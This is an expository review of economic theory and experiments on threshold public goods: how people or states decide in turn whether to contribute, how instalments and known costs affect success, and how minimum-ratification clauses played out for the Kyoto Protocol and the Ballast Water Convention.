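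Suppose five people decide in turn whether to join a movement, and its success is worth 1 to each of them. There is a 60% chance that two members are enough and a 40% chance that four are needed. If joining costs 0.5, the last two people both join if nobody has joined before them, because together they have a 60% chance of success. The first three foresee this and stay out, since any of them who joined would only replace one of the last two. The movement therefore succeeds 60% of the time.

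If the cost rises to 0.7, a 60% chance of success no longer justifies joining. The last two people will join only if two others have already joined without success, because they then know that four are needed and that success depends on both of them. The second and third people foresee this, so they join, knowing that either the movement will succeed at once or the last two will join too. They each pay 0.7 for certain success, and the first person free rides.

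In Mutluer's model, a higher cost reduces membership over most of the range but can sometimes increase it. In one example with four people, up to three join at a cost of 0.08, up to four at 0.10 and only up to two at 0.12. Larger populations allow larger jumps, and Mutluer shows that a small increase in cost can take a movement from a single participant to all its supporters.

Mutluer suggests this explains why repression sometimes backfires, citing the Amritsar massacre of 1919 and the police violence in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013. But such events also make people angrier and may change how much they value the cause, so they cannot show that the mechanism played a part. The result also depends on each member having only one chance to act. If the last two people in the example could wait for each other, seeing an early failure would not necessarily make them act promptly.

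Learning from others' decisions is most useful when free riding is impossible. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026) study people who receive imperfect private information about how difficult a task is. They can act at once, or wait one round, see how many others have acted, and then decide whether to act for a smaller reward. The option to wait can increase participation if waiting reduces the reward enough. Confident people then act first to avoid the reduction, and the others use the number who acted to judge whether the task is worth attempting. But only people who act receive a reward, so nobody can wait in the hope of benefiting from others' efforts.

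## Projects built up in instalments when costs are known

In the models so far, each member takes a single step of fixed size, and the others do not know what it costs. An older line of theory, with mostly more encouraging results, assumes instead that everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits and that members can pay a little at a time.

The idea of giving in instalments goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever gives first risks a million dollars on the other's word, so perhaps neither gives. If they split the money into many small gifts and take turns, each risks only one small gift at a time and can stop as soon as the other does. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested a version of the idea in the laboratory and credit Schelling with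 suggesting that repeated giving may build trust.

Even with small steps, whoever owes the last gift gains nothing by making it if both parties know it is the last, because the other has nothing left to withhold. The other party can foresee this and so has no reason to make the gift before it, and so on back to the first. A joint project can avoid this problem because the final contribution brings the benefit. Georgiadis and Powell's (2019) lecture notes on such projects focus on those in which each contribution brings the group a step closer and the whole payoff arrives once the total reaches a threshold.

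### Taking turns

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns making sunk contributions until they have covered the cost of a project. The game has only one equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete a project that would benefit them jointly.

For example, suppose two firms each gain 0.8 when the project is complete and nothing before then. Instalments can follow each other quickly, so let the discount factor be 0.9. Admati and Perry assume that a large payment costs more than the same sum paid in parts. Here the extra cost is small enough to leave out of the figures, but it determines what a firm does when it would otherwise be indifferent.

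The calculation works backwards from the final payment. A firm that pays the last r of the cost gets 0.8 − r. If it instead passes and its partner finishes the project a round later, it gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 without paying. It therefore finishes the project only if r is at most 0.08.

Now suppose that slightly more than 0.08 remains. The firm whose turn it is can pay the excess and let its partner finish, which gives it 0.72 minus its payment. If it passes, its partner will pay the excess instead, and the firm itself will have to finish two rounds from now. That prospect is worth 0.81 × (0.8 − 0.08), or 0.583. The firm is therefore willing to pay up to 0.72 − 0.583 = 0.137 at this stage. The same reasoning gives the earlier steps:

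| Cost still uncovered | What the firm does on its turn | Most it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.080 | Completes the project | 0.080 |
| 0.080 to 0.217 | Pays until 0.080 is left | 0.137 |
| 0.217 to 0.328 | Pays until 0.217 is left | 0.111 |
| 0.328 to 0.417 | Pays until 0.328 is left | 0.090 |
| 0.417 to 0.800 | Pays until the next such level is left | Falls toward zero |
| Above 0.800 | Pays nothing | 0 |

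From the third row on, each maximum payment is 0.81 times the one above it, so the total the firms can cover approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. A project that costs 0.4 takes four rounds, with payments of 0.072, 0.111, 0.137 and 0.080. Either firm could have paid the full cost at once and still gained 0.4.

A project that costs 1.2 never starts, although it is worth 1.6 to the two firms together and each would gain if they split the cost. This is because the firm that goes first always gets the same payoff as if it had covered the whole cost alone. Its partner's later payments save it money, but it loses just as much from the delay. For instance, if the first firm paid 0.783, leaving 0.417, its partner would then contribute and they would complete the project four rounds later. The first firm would lose 0.4 in today's terms, the same as if it had paid the full 1.2 itself.

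Patience does not help in this case. With a higher discount factor, the firms pay in smaller instalments and take more rounds, but the limit stays at 0.8. (A heavier surcharge on large payments would raise it, because sharing the work would then save the firms more.)

Admati and Perry found that the outcome becomes efficient if partners bear their costs only once the promised contributions cover the project. A firm can then offer 0.6 without fearing that its partner will exploit the offer by contributing too little to finish the project.

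A narrower promise can also be enough to start the project. In *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, Samejima (2020) takes a game by Compte and Jehiel, in which two players also alternate sunk contributions, and lets a player promise to pay a certain final amount if that payment would complete the project. If one firm in the example promises to pay the last 0.6, the other can pay the first 0.6 and be certain of a benefit worth 0.72, so it will not let the project lapse.

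### Paying at the same time

The 1.2 project can also succeed without a binding promise if both firms can pay in the same round. Suppose each firm is due to pay 0.6 immediately, and both expect a firm that holds back to have to cover the shortfall in the next round. Holding back then only delays the project and reduces the firm's gain from 0.20 to 0.18, so both pay. This is an equilibrium, but so is neither firm ever paying, because neither would cover 1.2 alone.

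Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, examined such simultaneous payments much more generally. Any player may contribute any amount in any round before the horizon, the last round in which contributions are possible. Everyone knows the costs and benefits but sees only the total contributed in each round. Marx and Matthews found that equilibria in which the group essentially completes the project exist under these conditions:

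- The horizon is long.
- The players' preferences are similar.
- The players are patient, or the rounds are short.

According to Duffy and colleagues' summary of the result, completing the project must also bring a distinct jump in benefit for several rounds to achieve more than one round can.

Instalments are most useful when the extra benefit from completing a project is too small to justify a member's whole share. For example, suppose two firms must spend a total of 2 to clean up a lake. Each unit spent immediately gives each firm a benefit of 0.6, so the firm that spends it has a net loss of 0.4. When the total reaches 2, each firm gets an extra 0.1.

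If there is only one round, neither firm will spend its share of 1. A firm that withholds its share saves a net 0.4 and loses only the extra 0.1. It would spend at most 0.25 to secure the 0.1, because the net cost of spending 0.25 is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

With three rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, they can complete the project. Each firm follows the schedule below as long as the other does, and both stop for good if either misses a payment:

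| Round | Each firm pays | Net loss on its own payment | What it forfeits by not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.168 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A firm that withholds its payment in the third round loses the extra 0.1. If it withholds in the second round, it loses its whole third-round gain, which is 0.15 from the other firm's payment plus the extra 0.1, minus its own net loss of 0.1. That gain is 0.15, or 0.135 when discounted to the second round. The threat to stop is credible because neither firm would cover more than 0.25 on its own. Each firm gains 0.265 overall, compared with 0.30 if they could complete the project at once, so the delay reduces the benefit by about an eighth.

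The same example shows why Marx and Matthews's conditions matter. Every round added at the start increases what a firm can lose by defaulting, but discounting reduces it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the increase outweighs the reduction, and with enough rounds the firms could complete a project of any size. At 0.5, each added instalment must be a quarter smaller than the one that follows it, so each firm's total stays below 1 however many rounds there are, and the firms never finish.

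The firm that values completion less limits the schedule. If completion were worth only an extra 0.02 to one of the firms, that firm would pay at most 0.05 in the last round.

If finishing the project brought no extra benefit, no firm would pay in the last round, so no firm would pay in the round before it either. This is the same problem as Schelling's last gift. A group with no last round can sometimes avoid it by making ever smaller payments indefinitely. Battaglini and Palfrey mention that efficient outcomes are also generally possible when benefits rise in proportion to contributions, as they do in this example before the project is finished.

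These results describe the best a group can do, and they require members to respond to a missed payment. Members can't respond this way if they look only at how much the group has accumulated, a restriction economists call a Markov equilibrium. *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* shows that, under this restriction, groups that do not cooperate give up large projects worth completing and take too long over those they complete. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2022), in *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, also find inaction and slow progress in a model of projects that several groups undertake together. The usual summary of this literature, that groups finish late but do finish, is therefore too optimistic as a general rule.

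### When members cannot take payments back

Sunk payments expose whoever pays first, but they also prevent others from undoing what the first payer has funded. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, compare the two effects in a model they first published in 2014. In each round, members divide an income between their own consumption and a lasting public good, such as a road or an art collection. The good has no threshold, and everyone benefits more as it grows. Members can later convert part of it back into private consumption in one version of the model, but not in the other.

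If members respond only to the current stock of the good, they build up more of it when contributions are irreversible. When one member adds to the stock, the others typically contribute less in future, and if contributions are reversible, the others can also take some of the stock out.

The ranking changes if members can base their behaviour on the whole history. The best equilibrium then achieves the ideal level of investment when contributions are reversible, but not when they are irreversible. This is probably because members have a stronger threat against a defaulter if they can withdraw past contributions than if they can only refuse to make new ones. Cooperation also tends to be gradual when contributions are irreversible, because a group that contributed everything at the start would have nothing left to withhold from a defaulter.

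### Known costs or small steps

The hopeful results differ from the private-cost model in two ways. When costs are known, a round without pledges doesn't make members more pessimistic about each other, and instalments reduce what the first contributor can lose. The three-firm example can separate these two effects.

The first case keeps the single, indivisible step and the discount factor of 0.5, but all three firms have the same cost and everyone knows it. If one firm joins alone, the other two still wait for each other, and each joins with some probability in every round until one of them completes the pair. Going first is worthwhile as long as the common cost is below about 0.32. With private costs, joining could stop for good once the lowest possible cost was above about 0.24, so knowing the costs modestly extends the range in which a firm will go first alone. At a known cost of 0.5,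 firms that all follow the same rule never start.

But known costs also let the firms assign roles. Naming two firms to join at once, which failed when costs were private, works at any common cost below 0.8, even without instalments.

Dividing the step into instalments may not help when costs are private. After a first round in which no firm committed, the lowest possible cost was 0.351 and going first was worth 0.21. A firm with that cost would risk only about 0.09 by paying a quarter of it. But the 0.21 depended on the firm taking the whole step, which left the group one member short and gave any willing firm a reason to finish. A quarter of a step leaves the group much further from its goal, and the others may not respond.

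They would also learn less from a small first payment. A firm that takes the whole step shows that it was willing to bear the whole cost, but a firm with a cost of 0.9 might make a small payment to draw the other two in and then stop.

Instalments could still help in another way, because if that firm had already paid 0.2, it would have only 0.7 left to pay and would gain by finishing. When costs are private, instalments might therefore bring in firms that would never have paid the full cost at once, or they might just leave many contributions half-finished. We cannot tell from this example which effect is larger.

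Known costs thus seem to be the main reason instalments help, because a small payment is useful mainly when the payer can predict how others will respond. They don't explain everything, however, because joining can stall even when every member would certainly complete a group that was one short. Instalments might matter most in such cases, provided that members can join in stages. A firm can do so by halting a project for a month before halting it for a year, but a country cannot ratify a treaty in small parts.

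Few studies combine instalments with private costs. Battaglini and Palfrey describe earlier work on contributions over time as almost exclusively about known preferences, and each step in their own model is all or nothing. They cite no model in which members with private costs contribute towards a threshold in instalments.

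## What happens in laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, groups reach a threshold more often when members decide in turn than when they all decide at once. This fits the three-firm example, where the chance to respond to others more than doubled the success rate. But in most of these experiments, the researcher sets the order of moves and everyone knows what contributing costs. Members therefore cannot wait for someone else to go first, and they have no reason to doubt that the others would gain from success.

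### Acting in turn

In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) gave each member of a five-person group a sum of money and let them choose whether to contribute it. If at least three contributed, all five received the good. Groups did significantly better when members decided in turn and saw every earlier decision than when they decided privately at the same time.

In a second experiment, later members saw only part of what had happened before. Groups that saw only the earlier refusals did significantly better than groups that saw only the earlier contributions. A likely explanation is that after two refusals, all three remaining members must contribute, and each of them knows it. Someone who sees two contributions may leave the last one needed to somebody else.

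Refusals thus seem to encourage others to contribute, whereas silence in the private-cost model discourages members from going first. In Erev and Rapoport's game, each person decides only once, so a refusal is final and leaves fewer people to meet the threshold. In the waiting game, a silent firm may still join later, so its rivals can keep hoping that it will.

In Normann and Rau (2015), *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, pairs of players also reached the threshold significantly more often, and earned more, when one player moved first. This happened even though the second player often punished a first mover who had given less than half of the required amount.

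Without a threshold, people can give less when they contribute in turn than when they contribute simultaneously, according to a theoretical result by the economist Hal Varian that Simon Gächter and his co-authors cite. The first person to contribute can give little and rely on the others to make up the difference. A threshold makes this riskier, because the others may decide that the gap is too large to fill.

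### Whether the largest contributor should start or finish

Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025), in *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, tested when a group member who can contribute much more than the rest should act. They ran the experiment at a laboratory in Venice with 360 participants in 90 groups of four. In each of twelve periods, the richer member received 76 tokens and the other three received 48 each. A project needed 132 tokens, or 60% of the group's total. The three poorer members could fund it by themselves, but the richer member and one other could not. Participants earned an average of about €17 for 90 minutes.

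The groups had to agree on a project as well as pay for it. They could choose among twelve projects, most of which nobody preferred. One project gave the richer member a bonus of 39 points and the other three members 27 each. In united groups, the other three shared a single favourite, which gave them 33 points each and the richer member 21. In divided groups, they had three equally good favourites and no obvious way to choose among them.

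A token a participant kept was worth 2 points. A token contributed to a successful project earned each of the four members 1 point, while a token contributed to a failed project was worth nothing. Contributions were therefore sunk, as in the waiting game.

The three poorer members always moved at the same time as one another. The richer member moved before them, with them or after them, and whoever moved later saw how much each project had already received. The groups funded a project in these shares of periods:

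| When the richer member acts | Divided groups | United groups |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| Together with the others | 47.8% | 58.9% |
| Last | 62.8% | 79.4% |

Overall, groups succeeded 72% of the time when members moved in sequence and 53% when they moved simultaneously, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Corazzini and colleagues also conclude that the richer member should move first in a divided group and last in a united one, but the evidence for this is weaker. Compared with simultaneous moves, having the richer member move first raised the success rate of divided groups by 28 percentage points (p = 0.009), and having the richer member move last raised that of united groups by 21 points (p = 0.058). But the conclusion depends on comparing moving first with moving last. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could easily explain both the 13-point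 advantage of moving first in divided groups and the 8-point advantage of moving last in united ones. Each treatment had only fifteen groups.

How participants divided their tokens suggests why the timing might matter. In divided groups, a richer member who went first put an average of 42 tokens into their own favourite and 12 into the others' favourites. This gave the group a project to coordinate on. For each extra token the leader put into a project, each of the other three added about 0.3, so together they nearly matched it. These groups funded the leader's favourite in 60% of periods and one of the others' favourites in 16%. United groups needed less guidance because they already had an obvious candidate.

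A richer member who goes last can add at most 76 tokens to a project, so it can succeed only if the other three members first put in at least 56. In united groups, these three put an average of 66 into their shared favourite, enough for the richer member to complete it. In divided groups, they put an average of 41 into the richer member's favourite and 32 into their own three favourites combined. At these averages, the richer member could not complete any project, even if willing.

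Corazzini and colleagues found no sign that first movers gave little and left the rest to the others, though in principle they could. When divided groups succeeded, the richer member contributed 61 or 62 tokens regardless of the order, while the others contributed about 30 each. Everyone also earned more on average when the group moved in sequence. In divided groups, the richer member earned 186 points per period when they moved first. When everyone moved simultaneously, they earned 145, slightly less than the 152 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

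This goodwill may be partly due to the design, because each group stayed together for all twelve periods and anyone who exploited the others had to play with them again. The experiment also cannot show whether having a richer member helps, since every group had one. According to *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players*, groups succeed less often when their members have unequal means.

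The most important difference between the experiment and the three firms' situation is that participants could not choose when to move. A firm that would rather commit last than first can wait, and if every firm prefers to commit last, none starts. The Venice results therefore show how much a group can gain from an agreed order of moves, but not how it could agree on one.

### Giving over many rounds

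People who can give repeatedly can also put off giving. In the draft paper *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, Wicker (2025) tested what happens when early contributions count for more. The experiment at Tilburg University had 300 participants in 60 groups of five. Each participant started with 36 units, worth €0.50 apiece, and could give up to 4 in each of nine rounds. The goal was 90 units, half of what the group had. If the group reached it, members kept whatever they had not given. If it fell short, each member had a 70% chance of losing that remainder.

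In half of the groups, all contributions counted equally. In the other half, each unit counted as 1.5 in the first three rounds and as 0.5 in the last three. The results were:

| | Equal weights | Early giving counts more |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the goal | 53% | 63% |
| Units given in rounds 1 to 3 | 28 | 38 |
| Units given in rounds 7 to 9 | 26 | 16 |
| Members who gave nothing in round 1 | 9% | 2% |
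| Average payoff in units | 13.1 | 14.9 |

The difference in success is three groups out of thirty and may well be due to chance. The shift towards early giving is much clearer. Part of the higher payoff comes from the rules, because a group that gave early could reach the goal with 60 units instead of 90. The experiment shows that people give earlier when delay makes their contributions less effective, but it doesn't establish whether more groups reach the threshold as a result.

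Even with equal weights, 91% of Wicker's participants gave something in the first round. They risked at most a ninth of their money by doing so, which may have made it easier to start. Other experiments suggest that people are more willing to give in small amounts. In *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution*, members of twelve groups of five gave more when they could choose the amount than when they had to give everything or nothing. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) found in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* that the chance to make small, binding commitments can increase contributions even without a threshold. They attribute this to people's willingness to give if they believe others are giving similar amounts.

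Instalments work in theory because members stop paying when somebody else misses a payment. Battaglini and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people behave this way. They used groups of three or five people to test their model of a lasting public good, which has no threshold. Some groups could take contributions back and others could not. In theory, the groups that could not should build up more than those that could if people respond only to the current stock, but less if people reward and punish past behaviour as effectively as possible.

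Groups built up a significantly larger stock of the public good when they could not take contributions back, as expected if people respond mainly to the current stock. Whether or not they could take contributions back, they built up too little, too slowly. Battaglini and colleagues also ran a one-period version in which the payoffs imitated the value of future play, but nobody could reward or punish anyone later. At many levels of the stock, participants contributed about as much as in the long game.

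This is discouraging for instalment plans, which depend on such reactions to past behaviour. But Battaglini and colleagues did find some dependence on history, and groups that could not withdraw contributions ended up with more of the good than predicted. They also mention an experiment by Vespa (2016), which suggests that people can sustain cooperation through history-dependent strategies when they have two actions to choose from but may fail when they have three. If so, a simple agreement to join or stay out might be easier to enforce than a detailed schedule of payments.

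### Reading other people's behaviour

Group members often watch each other for signs that they are serious. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) found that even a sign that requires very little of the person giving it can help if both sides give one. They paired students at random in each of twelve rounds. Each student had 10 units and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20. If the pair met it, each student received 15 units; otherwise, they lost what they had contributed.

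In one treatment, with 42 students, nobody could find out more about the threshold. In two others, with 100 and 127 students, each could pay 10 cents for a hint that was right 90% of the time. The hint itself always remained private, but in the larger treatment students could see whether their partner had bought one. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time without hints. With hints, their success depended on who had bought them:

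| Who bought a hint | Success when purchases were hidden | Success when purchases were visible |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | 69% |
| One | 30% | 29% |
| Neither | 24% | 19% |
| All pairs | 39% | 50% |

Visibility helped only the pairs in which both students had bought a hint. These pairs were more common when purchases were visible (54% of all pairs instead of 40%), which accounts for about a third of the overall gain. The rest comes from how students responded to seeing their partner's choice. Buyers who saw that their partner had also bought a hint gave 1.4 units more than buyers in the hidden treatment, while buyers who saw that their partner had not bought one gave 1.1 units less. A visible first step can therefore discourage contributions when only one side takes it.

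A programming error affected about 6% of the observations in some sessions. Stangenberg and Xu recalculated the results and found no strong differences in behaviour between these sessions and later ones without the error.

Without hints, 43% of pairs succeeded in the first round, but only 26% did in later rounds. Although the first figure is based on just 21 pairs, this decline is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing people stop joining over time. The students had a new partner each round, so they weren't learning about a particular person's costs. They may have become more pessimistic about strangers after losing money.

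In the private-cost model, members correctly infer each other's costs from their actions. Cox (2014), in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, found that people are poor at this kind of reasoning. About 170 participants at Ohio State University played twenty rounds in groups of five that changed each round. A project went ahead only if at least four members joined. Participants who stayed out received a fixed payoff of between 35 and 65 tokens, worth $0.20 each, so this was the cost of joining. If too few joined, those who had joined received the same payoff. Only members who had joined benefited from the project, so nobody could free ride.

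In the main version, the project was worth the average of five random numbers between 0 and 100, and each member saw only one of them. If joining costs 65, a member whose number is 60 should join, even though the other four numbers average 50 and the project therefore seems to be worth only 52. The project goes ahead only if at least three others join, and in equilibrium they join at this cost only if their own numbers are above about 56. If it goes ahead, the member can therefore expect it to be worth about 66, which is more than the cost of joining.

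At every cost, participants joined significantly less often than this reasoning implies. They joined about as often when each member's value depended on separate numbers, so other people's decisions contained no useful information. Cox concludes that participants failed to account for what others' decisions would reveal. This cannot be their only mistake, because in the version with separate numbers some participants joined at a cost of 65 even though the project's expected value could never exceed 60.

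Participants might have done better if they had seen others join first instead of imagining it. Cox notes that in experiments where an informed person leads, followers respond to the leader's choice. Silence is probably harder to interpret than a visible contribution.

Overlooking what silence implies would not lead firms to start joining again. A firm that learned nothing from a silent round would face the same choice as before, so if it waited once, it would wait again. The mistake could stall even a group that needs only one volunteer. In theory, such a group succeeds because each silent round makes its members less hopeful that somebody else will step in. If their hopes did not fall, they would keep waiting for each other.

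### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have tested Battaglini and Palfrey's waiting game directly. Such a test would need private costs, contributions that cannot be recovered, a threshold of at least two contributors, and players who can wait and watch what others do. Some experiments on turn-taking come close, because players choose in real time when to act and may not know each other's costs. But they study how people share a burden over repeated games, where someone who contributes in one game can expect others to contribute in later ones. Lien, Xiao and Zheng, in *The Effect of Observability on the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also study a game that unfolds over time, but their game needs only one volunteer, and in theory groups with that threshold do not stall.

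The three-firm example could be run as an experiment. A researcher would put three strangers in a group, give each a random private cost, and require at least two to join for the group to succeed. The game would end after each round with a probability of 50%, which has the same effect on incentives as a discount factor of 0.5. In equilibrium, groups would succeed in about 40% of games, compared with 32% if they had only one round. The researcher would need roughly 500 games of each kind to detect this difference reliably.

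An easier test would be to look at what happens after a first round in which nobody joins. According to the theory of stalling, nobody should join later if two members are needed, even if the game continues, but if one is enough, more than 40% of the groups that get another round should succeed in it. A clear difference between the two kinds of group would support the theory. If people joined about as often in both after a silent round, the theory would be wrong about how they behave, at least in the laboratory.

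## Treaties that take effect only after enough ratifications

Governments have played something like the waiting game for decades. Many treaties enter into force, or become binding on their members, only after enough states have ratified them. A government signs a treaty to announce that it intends to join, then ratifies it to give formal consent, which often requires a vote in parliament. Each ratification has an official date, so anyone can see the order in which states joined and the point at which joining slowed.

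### What a minimum does

A state that ratifies early takes on few duties until enough others have ratified, whereas a firm in the waiting game pays as soon as it joins. The state therefore risks little if the others never ratify. The clause setting the minimum number of ratifications protects early joiners, much like a pledge that binds only if enough others make it.

A minimum can also discourage free riding. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) helps explain why. Suppose ten states have the same known costs. Cutting pollution costs a state 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No state will act alone. Treaty members decide together, and they gain from acting once there are four of them, because 4 × 0.3 is more than 1. If one of the four left, the other three would stop, so none wants to leave. But no fifth state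 wants to join, because it would gain 0.5 as a member and already gains 1.2 as an outsider.

Now suppose that the treaty takes effect only with a higher number of members:

| Minimum number of members | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | No outsiders |

If a treaty among ten states needs seven ratifications to take effect and exactly seven join, each member has a reason to stay because the treaty would fail without it. The other three states free ride and do better than the members, so every state would like to be one of the three. Requiring all ten to ratify leaves no room for free riding, but it lets any single state block the treaty.

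The value of that veto depends on whether the other nine can lower the minimum. If they cannot, the holdout's ratification is worth 2 to each of them, and together they would pay up to 18 for it. If they can lower the minimum to nine, they gain 1.7 each without the holdout, and its joining adds only 2.7 to their combined gain. The holdout would then get 2.7 by staying out and 2 by joining. Barrett raises the same doubt about very high minimums, because states may not believe that the others would give up a treaty when one of them refused.

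In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let states choose the minimum first and then decide whether to join. They found that states can settle on a minimum below full membership, and that even states that do not intend to join may agree to it. These outsiders may agree because they benefit when more of the others commit. In the table, an outsider gains 2.1 if the minimum is seven but only 1.2 if it is four.

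### The Kyoto Protocol and the wait for Russia

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. It had two thresholds. At least 55 parties had to ratify it, and they had to include industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The secretariat of the UN climate convention published every ratification date and emissions share in UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005). Adding them up, and counting the European Community as a party, gives this sequence:

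| Date | Parties | Share of 1990 emissions | Latest to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 31 | 0% | Developing countries only |
| 23 May 2002 | 55 | 2.4% | Iceland |
| 4 June 2002 | 74 | 35.8% | EU members, Japan |
| End of 2002 | 101 | 43.9% | Poland, Canada, New Zealand |
| 17 November 2004 | 127 | 44.2% | Switzerland, many developing countries |
| 18 November 2004 | 129 | 61.6% | Russia |

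Small island states were the first to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Fiji ratified on the day it signed, in September 1998, and Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu followed within two months. The Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries, so joining required little of them. Romania was the first industrialised country to ratify, in March 2001.

The industrialised countries had a reason to wait that the models leave out. Boisson de Chazournes writes in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that many signatories were reluctant to ratify before they knew the detailed rules, which negotiators completed only in November 2001. Until then, governments could not be sure what the Protocol would cost them, while members in the waiting game know their own costs from the start. Once the rules were settled and parliaments had approved ratification, the share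 rose by 33 percentage points in twelve days.

By then the United States, with 36.1% of the emissions, had withdrawn. The industrialised countries that ratified before Russia had 44.2%, so before the withdrawal either the United States or Russia could have carried the total past 55%. Without the United States, all industrialised countries except Russia had at most 46.5% between them, so Russia, with 17.4%, became indispensable.

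Japan's and Germany's ratifications mattered almost as much as Russia's. Russia's ratification in 2004 brought the total to 6.6 points above the threshold, which is less than the share of Japan (8.5%) or Germany (7.4%), so it would not have been enough if either had stayed out. But being pivotal gives a state bargaining power only until it joins, and Japan and Germany had ratified in 2002, while Russia could still withhold its ratification.

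Some countries may have used their bargaining power before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In November 2001 the parties to the climate convention limited how much credit each industrialised country could claim for managing its forests. UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) gives limits of 13 million tonnes of carbon a year for Japan, 12 million for Canada and 1.24 million for Germany. The parties started from a common formula but also considered national circumstances, so the differences don't prove that countries bargained for higher limits.

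Russia's case is more suggestive. Its limit was 17.63 million tonnes until a separate decision raised it to 33 million. The draft in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) describes the new figure as correcting an error, though another version of the draft gives 25 million. Whatever the technical grounds, Russia's limit nearly doubled in the year the American withdrawal made Russia indispensable.

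Russia did not need the extra credits to meet its target. It only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and its economic collapse had left them 38% below that level in 1999, as Douma and Ratsiborinskaya report in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*. It could sell the surplus to other countries. But the American withdrawal, which made Russia pivotal, also removed a large potential buyer and so reduced what Russia could earn by joining.

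Russia sent mixed signals for the next three years. In September 2002, its prime minister promised to ratify the Protocol in the very near future, while a deputy minister complained at the same summit that Russia had no economic interest in it. A year later, Moscow hosted a conference that should have been the first meeting of the Protocol's parties, and President Putin declined to name a date for ratification. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, warned that the Protocol would doom Russia to poverty because each percentage point of growth raised emissions by 2%. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya point out that the economy had grown by 30% between 1998 and 2003 while emissions rose much more slowly.

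Russia posed the same problem as the firm that has a cost of 0.7 but claims a cost of 0.9. Other governments could see from Russia's emissions that compliance would be cheap, but they could not see how strongly its leaders objected to the Protocol for other reasons, or how long they would hold out. Russia lost little by waiting, because the limits would not apply until 2008 anyway.

Russia probably wanted easier entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 21 May 2004, the European Union agreed to support its application and dropped a demand that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Putin told reporters the same day that "the EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO" and that Russia would speed up its ratification, according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*. The government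 sent the Protocol to parliament that autumn, the lower house approved it by 334 votes to 73, and Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November. The Protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

An account on European Sources Online gives evidence against a straightforward trade, with EU officials insisting that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. However, the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen had told a German parliamentary committee in January 2004 that Russia seemed to want a political package of the two issues. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* cites a campaigner at the World Wildlife Fund who said that Russia's economics ministry wanted to use the Protocol in this way. Together with Putin's own statement, these reports make a link very likely. It is harder to say how much the EU conceded in return for the ratification,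 because the two sides had been negotiating over trade for six years and each had other reasons to finish.

The number of parties was a poor measure of progress throughout. Between the end of 2002 and Russia's ratification, 26 more parties joined, but the emissions share rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Another 28 joined in the year after Russia ratified, when the threshold had already been met.

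### Ballast water and the last fraction of a percent

Ships take on ballast water for stability and often release it thousands of miles away, along with the larvae and microbes in it. The Ballast Water Management Convention, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted in February 2004, requires ships to treat this water or exchange it at sea. The convention would take effect twelve months after at least 30 states, together holding at least 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage, had ratified it.

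As with Kyoto, the required number of states was easier to reach than the required share. By 7 September 2016, 51 states had joined, but their fleets made up 34.87% of world tonnage, according to the shipping blog ajishnavigator (2016). Finland joined the next day, raising the total to 35.1441% (IMO 2016). The convention entered into force on 8 September 2017, more than thirteen years after its adoption.

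Finland's position looks like Russia's but was much weaker. The convention was short by 0.13% of world tonnage, and almost two thirds of the world's fleet belonged to states that had not joined. Any of those states with a large enough fleet could have supplied the missing tonnage, so Finland had little to bargain with, and there is no sign that anyone offered it a concession. In the waiting game, this is the case where the group is one member short and has several possible volunteers, so joining can be slow but does not stall.

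In the models, everyone knows how many members have joined and how many more are needed. The states outside the convention may not have known how close it was to taking effect. When Indonesia ratified in November 2015, the convention seemed to have passed 35%, but Indonesia's fleet turned out to be smaller than documented, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Ballast Water Convention to enter into force in 2017* (2016). Reaching the threshold took another ten months.

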